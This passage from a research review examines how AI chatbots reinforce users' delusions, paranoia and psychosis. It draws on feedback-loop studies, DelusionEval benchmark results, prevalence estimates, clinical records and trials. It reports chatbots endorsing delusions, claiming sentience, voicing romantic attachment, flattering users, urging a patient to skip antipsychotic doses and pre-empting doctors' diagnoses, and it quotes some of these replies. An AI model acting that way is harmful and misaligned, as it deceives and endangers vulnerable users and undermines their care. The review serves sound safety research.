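A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, as would be expected if the influence runs both ways. The coefficient was 0.374 for the chatbot's influence on the user and 0.450 for the user's influence on the chatbot. The analysis controlled for the pairing, the point in the conversation and each side's own previous level of paranoia.

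The researchers built some of the loop into the instructions by telling some simulated users to be paranoid and some chatbots to encourage them. They argue that the chatbot personas stand in for habits a chatbot might pick up over a longer conversation, but they did not test whether it would. One model also wrote both sides of the conversations and rated the results. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking. The study is better evidence that this model adapted to paranoid messages in unhelpful ways.

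### The loop in real conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the same two-way influence in the chat logs of the 19 people who had reported harm. Using existing labels for whether each message endorsed a delusion, they fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional too. In the model, this influence fades from turn to turn, but it adds up if new delusional messages arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded.

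The researchers estimated four kinds of influence. The half-life in the table is the number of turns a message's influence takes to fall by half. The last column gives the average accumulated influence as a multiple of the odds.

| Influence | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on the odds of endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
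| User on the user's own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted much longer. In about a quarter of its messages, its earlier replies had raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

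A chatbot that has told a user he has discovered a new physics may keep saying so because that is consistent with its earlier replies, even if his latest message is ordinary. This complicates the usual explanation that chatbots feed delusions because they agree with users. Consistency is usually desirable, and researchers are trying to make models more consistent.

The statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. But with 390,447 messages, even a weak influence could pass such a test. A better fit also can't prove causation. If a user and a chatbot spend two hours discussing whether the chatbot is conscious, many of its messages will endorse a delusion because the subject hasn't changed. A sleepless night or a quarrel at home could also affect the user's messages without appearing in the log.

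Mehta and colleagues thought it unethical to settle the question by deliberately drawing people into long delusional conversations. They also measured only how endorsements spread, so their results don't show how well a correction would work.

### Replaying real conversations to newer models

DelusionEval tests how newer models respond once such a conversation is under way. Moore and colleagues selected 589 stretches of real conversation, most close to 20 messages long, from 18 people. They chose stretches that clearly contained at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm.

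For each user message in a stretch, the model under test received the original conversation up to that point, including the old chatbot's replies, and wrote its own reply. GPT-5.1 judged whether the new reply showed the behaviour. The researchers then discarded that reply and returned to the original transcript for the next message. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters (kappa = .509).

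The researchers tested 16 models, and the table gives results for some of them. Each figure is based on stretches of conversation chosen for the behaviour in that column. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in the original transcript | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
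| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2% | 9.7% | 14.3% | 69.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
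| Qwen3.5-397B, low reasoning | 19.4% | 26.7% | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o. It almost never endorsed a delusion, and it discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o did. It discouraged violence in 51.0% of replies, compared with 7.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and companies have released newer models since.

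Newer models did not always do better, however. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o but endorsed delusions half as often. Grok 4.20, which is much newer than either, endorsed them in most of its replies.

Larger models were not consistently safer. When one user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it doesn't have feelings in the human sense, while the full-sized GPT-5.4 said the user's message "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me". The small Qwen model had low rates of most harmful behaviours but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a single overall score could be very misleading.

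Letting models reason for longer before replying made little difference. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour fell by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Qwen's written reasoning suggests one way reasoning can fail. A user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception" and urging them to respect their own AI's autonomy. The model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be literally sentient, but that the conversation was a kind of fiction in which it could be alive through her love. It then told her that this was the mission it was born for.

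Comparisons with the original transcripts exaggerate how much models have improved. GPT-4o probably wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again. They selected stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, so a new attempt by the same model would tend to look better. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories that the test left out. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is fairer because both models received the same conversations under the same conditions.

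The sample is small, particularly for the most serious harms. The conversation excerpts used to test whether models discouraged self-harm came from only six people, and those for violence from four. The main comparisons between models still held up when the researchers removed any one participant. OpenAI and Google supported the work, and an OpenAI model did best, which is a reason for others to repeat the study. The team has published its code.

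### What 350 earlier messages change

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4, one of the best models in the test, more of the conversation that came before each stretch. Its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% with no additional messages to 41.1% with 350.

The two percentages don't come from exactly the same set of conversations, because only long ones had 350 earlier messages to add. The long conversations may have been harder to handle even without those messages. The rates also count every reply in the selected stretches, even though some of the user's messages may not have called for a warning.

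Another analysis accounted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. For each additional 100 messages, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points and declarations of attachment and similar behaviour by about 6, while discouragement of harm fell by about 4. Sycophancy and active encouragement of harm showed no clear change. The changes therefore seem to come from more than the model copying its earlier bad replies, though the researchers did not establish the other causes.

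### Why testing one reply at a time misses the loop

Many safety tests send a model one worrying message and score the answer. The model then has no earlier replies to stay consistent with and no long history to adapt to. The 30.0% and 41.1% rates show that the same model can look noticeably safer with less of the conversation in view. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) takes Ifländer and colleagues' concern about harms that no single reply reveals and extends it to emerging psychosis.

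A low failure rate per reply can also be misleading. If 1% of replies are bad and failures are independent, a conversation with 200 replies has an 87% chance of containing at least one. In a loop, failures aren't independent, because one bad reply makes the next more likely. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a model can recover after a bad reply as well as how often it produces one. DelusionEval partly tests recovery by putting the model into a conversation where another chatbot has already gone wrong.

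Like SIM-VAIL, though, DelusionEval tested the models through a programming interface, without a consumer app's saved memories or its standing instructions and other safeguards. The lack of memories matters particularly for the feedback loop between user and model, because in an app a saved note could bring back last month's delusion even after the user starts a new chat.

Replaying old conversations also prevents the user from reacting to a better reply. Suppose a new model gently questions a man's belief that his chatbot is conscious. He might calm down, argue, or leave for a chatbot that agrees with him. In DelusionEval, however, his next message is the one he wrote after the old chatbot encouraged him, and that encouragement is back in the context. The score therefore doesn't reflect whether the new model would have prevented the spiral at the start or driven him away with a polite correction.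 Simulated users can respond to what the model writes, but only in the ways their designers and the underlying model make likely. Mehta and colleagues suggest training them on real delusional conversations, which would make their reactions more realistic, but few people have donated such conversations so far.

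## How common are these harms, and how far do chatbots cause them?

Donated logs and simulated users show how a conversation can go wrong, but not how many people have such conversations. AI companies and clinics can each supply only part of an estimate, because the companies have the conversations but rarely learn what happened to the user afterwards, and clinics know what happened to some patients but rarely see what the chatbot wrote.

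### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress in a given week:

- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

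ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million in each of the other categories. The categories overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once.

OpenAI warns that a system that finds a useful share of such rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of one million users, 500 show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500, it flags 700 people in all, or 0.07%, while the true rate is 0.05%. More than four in ten of the flagged users show no such signs. OpenAI gives no error rates for its own system and describes its estimates as initial.

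More importantly, the estimates measure distress among users, not harm done by the product. A woman who writes that she is planning suicide counts whether ChatGPT persuades her to call a friend or makes her more determined, and even if she was suicidal long before she opened the app. Other people may be harmed without being counted. For example, Bowen Wan's questions about her epilepsy medicine might not have fitted any of the three categories.

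The estimates are now a year old. The newer OpenAI results described in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* concern how well models reply, not how many users are in distress. OpenAI's first figures on teenagers, released in October 2026, cover time spent. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours on end. More than 80% of those who did had made at least one learning-related request, so a long session isn't necessarily a sign of trouble.

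### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

Getting closer to harm requires looking at the chatbot's replies as well as the user's state. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this for about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion, where the user could come to hold false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
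- Value judgement distortion, where the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion, where the user leaves important decisions or personal messages to Claude and carries out what it writes.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model first discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely, including vulnerability, which covers mental-health crises, major upheavals and isolation. The table gives approximate rates from the summary Anthropic published with the paper.

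| What the conversation contained | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that the user was vulnerable | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

These are shares of conversations, while OpenAI's figures are shares of users, so they can't be compared directly. The Claude figures also depend on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared less than 1% of the time. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8% according to the paper, or nearer 9.5% according to a chart in Anthropic's summary. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice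 could therefore have a much higher overall rate, even if it replied exactly as Claude does.

A rating of severe potential means only that the conversation could have distorted the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator or ending a relationship. In 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, the user had done something that seemed to go against their own values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once.

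The researchers consider these rates a lower bound, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is probably right, but Claude's rating errors could make the rates too high or too low. In a check, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as a success.

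Conversations with more vulnerable users were more likely to have potential for distortion. Among conversations with that potential, those with more vulnerable users were also more likely to show signs that distortion had happened. This is the best evidence from ordinary use that vulnerability and bad outcomes go together, but it doesn't show that vulnerability made Claude's replies worse. People in a crisis ask about more serious things, which could explain some of the link. The same model also rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings.

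### Approval first, regret later

Claude's users can click a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, the share was well below average.

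Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief were an exception, and continued to approve of their conversations more than average. If developers rely on users' regret to find harms, they will learn about some bad advice, such as advice to send a message the user later regretted. But they will miss many delusions, because someone who still believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain.

The share of conversations that users rated and that had moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any model. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Users may also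 have had fewer ordinary failures to report as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. The trend is therefore weak evidence that chatbots were becoming more harmful.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They created 360 prompts likely to draw out distorting replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. The preference model then chose the best reply from groups of different sizes. If it favoured distorting replies, it should have chosen them more often as the groups grew, but their share hardly rose or fell. It was therefore better than users' raw approval, which leaned towards distortion, but it did little to correct the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies was sometimes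 inconsistent.

### Other explanations for the same events

Suppose a man stops sleeping, becomes suspicious of his colleagues and spends his nights talking to a chatbot. A month later he is in hospital with psychosis. His illness may have begun before the conversations, and the sleeplessness and suspicion may be why he talked to the chatbot so much. This would be reverse causation, where the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. His family may still blame the chatbot because the conversations came before he was admitted to hospital.

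People who turn to chatbots for support may also differ from those who don't (self-selection). *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey in which 13.1% of people aged 13 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental-health advice, and a government study in which 40% of adolescents with major depression in 2023 received no treatment. If an untreated teenager confides in a chatbot and gets worse, the lack of treatment may be the cause.

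Psychosis can also follow chatbot use by coincidence. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* reports that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental-health advice, and that psychosis most often begins at those ages. Some of these users would develop psychosis soon after using a chatbot even if it had no effect on them.

Saying that a chatbot caused harm can mean that it started an illness, made an existing one worse, or influenced what an ill person did. Stein-Erik Soelberg had serious problems years before he used ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not start them, but it could still have contributed to his mother's death.

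### How many cases would happen anyway?

A simple calculation shows how many cases coincidence alone could produce. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and Google claims more than 750 million users for its Gemini chatbot. Many people use both, so suppose that chatbots have 1.2 billion users altogether. Suppose also that 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Then

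$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{25}{100{,}000} = 300{,}000$$

If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, about 300,000 of 1.2 billion chatbot users would do so even if chatbots had no effect. That is almost 6,000 a week, and many of them would have used a chatbot in the days before they fell ill. The rate is an assumption, since incidence varies with age, place and the definition of psychosis, but halving it would still leave 150,000 cases a year.

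Journalists could accurately report hundreds of cases of people becoming psychotic while using chatbots without showing that chatbots had harmed anyone. Digital Trends cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in one year. Such a count can't show how many of these deaths would have happened anyway.

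By the same calculation, if chatbots raised the number of new cases by 5%, an extra 15,000 people would become psychotic each year. That would be a very serious harm, but it could easily go unnoticed because a 5% rise could be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in diagnosis, drug use or access to care.

Coincidence could explain why a man became delusional in the same month that he used a chatbot, but not why the chatbot told him his delusion was true. Chat logs can show that the chatbot behaved badly even if the timing was a coincidence.

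The 300,000 is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.07% either. OpenAI's estimate covers everyone who shows possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, including people who have been ill for decades, while the 300,000 covers only new cases of psychosis over a year.

### What clinicians' notes record

Clinical records can at least confirm that the people involved were ill. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025) searched notes from the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric service for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. According to PsyPost, the service treated nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025 and produced more than ten million notes.

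They found 181 relevant notes about 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 whose delusions worsened. The 38 are about 0.07% of all the patients whose notes were searched. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is the same percentage, but this is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things.

The notes probably miss many cases, since clinicians may not ask about chatbots or record the answer. Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg", according to Neuroscience News, which also reports that the study does not establish a direct causal link. He nevertheless argues, in Aarhus University's *New research*, that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That seems reasonable as advice to patients, because caution has few downsides and the potential harm is severe, but it is not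 an estimate of how large the risk is.

A larger review in the United States reached similar results. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched records dated December 2022 to April 2026 from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental-health care, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. In 28 of these patients, the notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

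The researchers then sorted the 28 patients by the part the chatbot seemed to have played. In 18 cases it had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it had become the subject of a delusion, and in three it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had previously taken psychiatric medicines. These figures suggest that chatbots more often worsen an illness than start one.

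Even so, 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 who had used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially susceptible early in the illness. This is plausible because new delusions may be less fixed and patients may be looking for an explanation. However, clinicians may also ask new patients more questions, and so hear more about chatbots.

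The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone in the search. Bergson and colleagues write that this converges with OpenAI's estimates, including one that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. But the first figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of messages, so their similarity means little. The search covered patients with all kinds of mental-health problems, so 0.013% is not the risk for people with psychosis. The share among patients with psychosis would be higher.

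Of the 28 cases, 24 were recorded after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's sycophancy might have contributed, but many more people were also using chatbots by then. A more basic limitation is that the raters formed the "AI psychosis" group from patients whose notes described chatbot use as making symptoms worse. The study therefore can't test whether the clinicians were right about the cause.

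A single well-documented case can sometimes show what came first. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania and psychosis. A chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. They considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, but not the primary cause. Such a report can rule out the chatbot as the sole cause of one man's illness, but it can't show how much sooner he might have recovered without it.

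Clinicians' impressions agree with the records. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) summarises a *New York Times* survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, who mostly described bad experiences. One forensic psychiatrist said chatbots had intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she had evaluated over violent felony charges. A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated, some of whom may be among the 28. But clinicians mainly see people who are unwell, so they would rarely meet someone a chatbot had helped keep out of hospital.

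*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that this evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show whether symptoms came before heavy chatbot use, although something else, such as a drug or a bereavement, could still have caused both.

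### What a randomised trial can and can't show

Random assignment deals with self-selection because chance decides who gets which treatment. Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked participants to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about anything they liked, a personal topic or an impersonal one.

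The type of chatbot made little difference. People who used either voice ended up less lonely than people who used text, but by only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Even these comparisons do not rest purely on random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, and people who used a voice talked for longer.

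On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of holidays or the change of season.

The result most relevant to harm is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on it. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. But they did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to the chatbot more.

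The participants also used the chatbot much less than the people in the 19 logs. They averaged about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about conversations that last all night.

The trial was also far too small to detect rare harms. At the assumed rate of 25 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of new cases among 981 people in four weeks is about 0.02. If chatbots raised that rate tenfold, the expected number would be about 0.2, so most trials of this size would still have no cases. A trial would need to follow roughly 94,000 people with a chatbot and 94,000 without one for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate.

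Randomised experiments can detect smaller, more common effects. For example, Cheng and her co-authors found that people were more certain after affirming replies than after critical ones. This is causal evidence for one step towards harm, though they measured certainty only immediately afterwards.

### Trials that looked for benefits

Chatbots may also prevent harm, which counts of bad outcomes don't capture. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and some suggesting that chatbots could help prevent suicide. Some of the Danish patients also seemed to benefit from using chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

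The best-known positive trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built. In results published in 2025, people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more over four weeks with Therabot than similar people on a waiting list. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with. But a comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effect of receiving attention or expecting to improve. The trial also doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT would help.

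Results for other kinds of chatbot are even harder to apply. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) explains that some mental-health chatbots follow a fixed decision tree, while others use AI. Decision-tree chatbots can't produce unscripted replies that support a delusion, so a good safety record for them is weak evidence that a large language model is safe.

Longer studies of conversational AI have been less encouraging. Sharma and colleagues report that two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. An average effect near zero could mean that the chatbots had little effect on anyone, or that they helped some people and harmed others. An average can easily hide such harm when only a small minority of users is at risk.

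AI companies can best detect differences in that minority, because they can compare versions of a model across large numbers of users. OpenAI already tests new versions on a small share of its users before release. If it randomly assigned 10 million people to each of two versions, its own estimate implies that about 7,000 people in each group would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With independent oversight, researchers could check whether those signs lasted longer with one version than with the other. The comparison would not show what happens to people who use no chatbot, and researchers would lose track of anyone who stopped using ChatGPT, including because they were in hospital.

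## Why are the harms harder to undo than the fault in the model?

A company could compare two versions of its chatbot to learn which one to withdraw, but withdrawing it would not undo the harm it had already done to users. In April 2025 OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. Developers can do this because they keep the old weights, and a copy works as well as the original. They have no similar way to restore a user's savings, marriage or state of mind to what it was before the conversations began.

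The contrast isn't absolute, because restoring a model's previous version may leave an older tendency to flatter in place, and many people recover from the harms. Death and some injuries are permanent. People can sometimes regain money, a job, a home or a marriage, but usually with great difficulty and only if somebody else agrees. False beliefs and distress can fade, sometimes within days and sometimes over many months.

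### What people lost

The Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit that supports people who say a chatbot harmed them, has collected their accounts. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports from between August 2025 and February 2026. The affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusional beliefs.

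| Outcome | Reports that mention it, out of 185 |
|---|---|
| Isolation | 105 |
| Relationship breakdown | 61 |
| Admission to hospital | 39 |
| Job loss | 31 |
| Financial loss | 17 |
| Loss of home | 17 |
| Divorce | 11 |
| Arrest | 9 |
| Loss of child custody | 5 |
| Death by suicide | 4 |

One report can appear in several rows. Nobody verified the accounts, and people wrote to the project because they blamed a chatbot, so the numbers don't show how common these losses are or what caused them. Isolation appears in 84% of the second-hand reports but 31% of the first-hand ones, perhaps because relatives write in about the more severe cases.

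Updating the model cannot help the four people who died. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports that link delusional spirals to at least 14 deaths, though this link does not prove that the chatbot caused them.

### What a four-week delay costs

Because some harms are final, the speed of a correction matters even if the correction itself is perfect. Suppose that a fault causes one extra severe harm each week for every million people who use a chatbot, and that the chatbot has a billion weekly users. If the company takes four weeks to correct the fault, the number of people harmed is

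$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 4 = 4{,}000$$

Correcting the fault after four days would reduce this to about 570 people, while a fault that lasted a year would harm 52,000. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a fault that almost no user notices could still harm thousands.

Such a fault would also be hard to find before release. If the company tried the new version on 100,000 people for a week, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no extra cases.

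The figure of 4,000 also excludes harms already under way when the correction arrives. A user halfway through a chatbot's plan for reducing her medicine may finish it without opening the app again. The plan that Bowen Wan's parents describe would have taken about 25 days.

### Acts that other people have to help reverse

James, a man in upstate New York, spent $900 on a computer to free from OpenAI a chatbot he thought was conscious, according to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives* (2026). Many people could recover from that loss, but Daniel, a software architect who had spent more than 20 years at a large financial company, lost far more. In Futurism's *A Man Bought Meta's AI Glasses, and Ended Up Wandering the Desert*, he describes a six-month spiral with Meta's AI, during which he travelled into the desert to wait for aliens. His delusions have faded, but he is deep in debt, out of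 work and depressed, and his four children don't talk to him.

Daniel can't reverse most of this alone. An employer has to hire him, his creditors have to wait, and his children have to want to talk to him again. They may reasonably hesitate, since they remember how he behaved and can't be sure it won't happen again.

A break with family or friends also removes people who might have helped. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT. One user described people who withdrew from friends trying to support them and felt justified because ChatGPT kept telling them they were right. In one press report listed in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a chatbot encouraged a person with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress to cut off the people who were helping, and the person later needed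 hospital treatment for psychosis. In another, a chatbot advised a man to stop a prescribed medicine, take more ketamine and end all his social ties.

A person who stops taking a medicine can start again, but they may relapse first. *What is Minimally Adequate Treatment of Psychosis* summarises long-term trials with more than 13,500 patients with stable schizophrenia, in which nearly all the antipsychotic drugs tested prevented relapse better than a placebo over 6 to 12 months.

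Missed doses can also mislead doctors. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in his first episode of psychosis who spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. When he worried about his medicine, Noah validated his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. After six weeks he had improved only a little, and his doctors could easily have concluded that the drug didn't work. The team learned the likely reason only because a peer-support worker had won his trust. With his agreement, they switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a pill.

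### Why a delusion can survive the evidence against it

Delusions often persist after someone corrects them, so a better model may not be able to undo much of the damage by telling users the truth. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, describe a woman who believed that a man loved her and was going to propose. When she telephoned him, he told her that he did not love her and could barely remember who she was, but she held on to her belief.

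One family of theories explains delusions with two factors. The first is a strange experience that suggests the belief. In the Capgras delusion, for example, people believe an impostor has replaced someone they love, and they lack the usual bodily response to a familiar face. The second factor is a problem with how the person forms or rejects beliefs. Some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack the response to familiar faces but never develop the delusion, so the strange experience is not enough by itself. Researchers disagree about whether the second factor is a bias in reasoning or a failure to give up the belief later.

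Another theory, developed mainly for schizophrenia, is based on the brain's predictions. The brain constantly compares what it expects with what happens, and normally ignores small mismatches. If it treats trivial mismatches as important, a row of coloured doors can suddenly seem to need an explanation, and a secret message would explain them. Telling the person there is no message removes the explanation but leaves the feeling that the doors mean something.

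People with delusions also tend to favour evidence that supports the belief and discount evidence that doesn't, which psychologists call a bias against disconfirming evidence. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes the opposite skill, belief flexibility, as the ability to consider that one may be mistaken, take in new information and think of alternatives. According to *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier reviews, patients with less belief flexibility hold their delusions with more conviction. The association is medium to large, but it doesn't show which causes the other.

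Most of this research concerns people with diagnosed illnesses. Many people who spiral with a chatbot have no diagnosis, and their beliefs may be easier to change. Bortolotti and Miyazono add that conviction can fluctuate even in clinical delusions, sometimes because of experience, reflection or a challenge from someone else.

### When the correction comes from the same chatbot

Suppose a man is 90% sure that his chatbot has shown him a hidden message. The company then updates the model, and the chatbot tells him that the message was never real. He thinks there is a 90% chance that the chatbot would deny a fake message. But he also believes that the company censors it, so he thinks there is an 80% chance that it would deny a real one. By Bayes' rule, his odds become

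$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{0.8}{0.9} = \frac{8}{1}$$

His confidence falls only from 90% to 89%. If he instead asked someone he considers independent, who he thinks would deny a real message only 10% of the time, the same denial would reduce his confidence to 50%.

James, for example, kept his project secret because he thought OpenAI would shut the chatbot down if it found out, and several of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had similar fears. But it is unknown how often users dismiss a correction as censorship.

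A chatbot can also give users reasons to dismiss other people's corrections before they hear them. The man with drug-induced psychosis whom Shah and Morrin treated asked ChatGPT why he was in hospital. It replied that the intensity of his experience could "easily be interpreted by others as a mental health crisis". When he asked what mania was, it told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight, while he was "checking in, wanting care". So by the time a doctor told him he was manic, he already had a reason to think the doctor had misunderstood.

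Better replies from the same model may still help somewhat. In the SIM-VAIL simulations, replacing one bad reply with a safer one slightly improved the conversation that followed.

### Conversations that did reduce false beliefs

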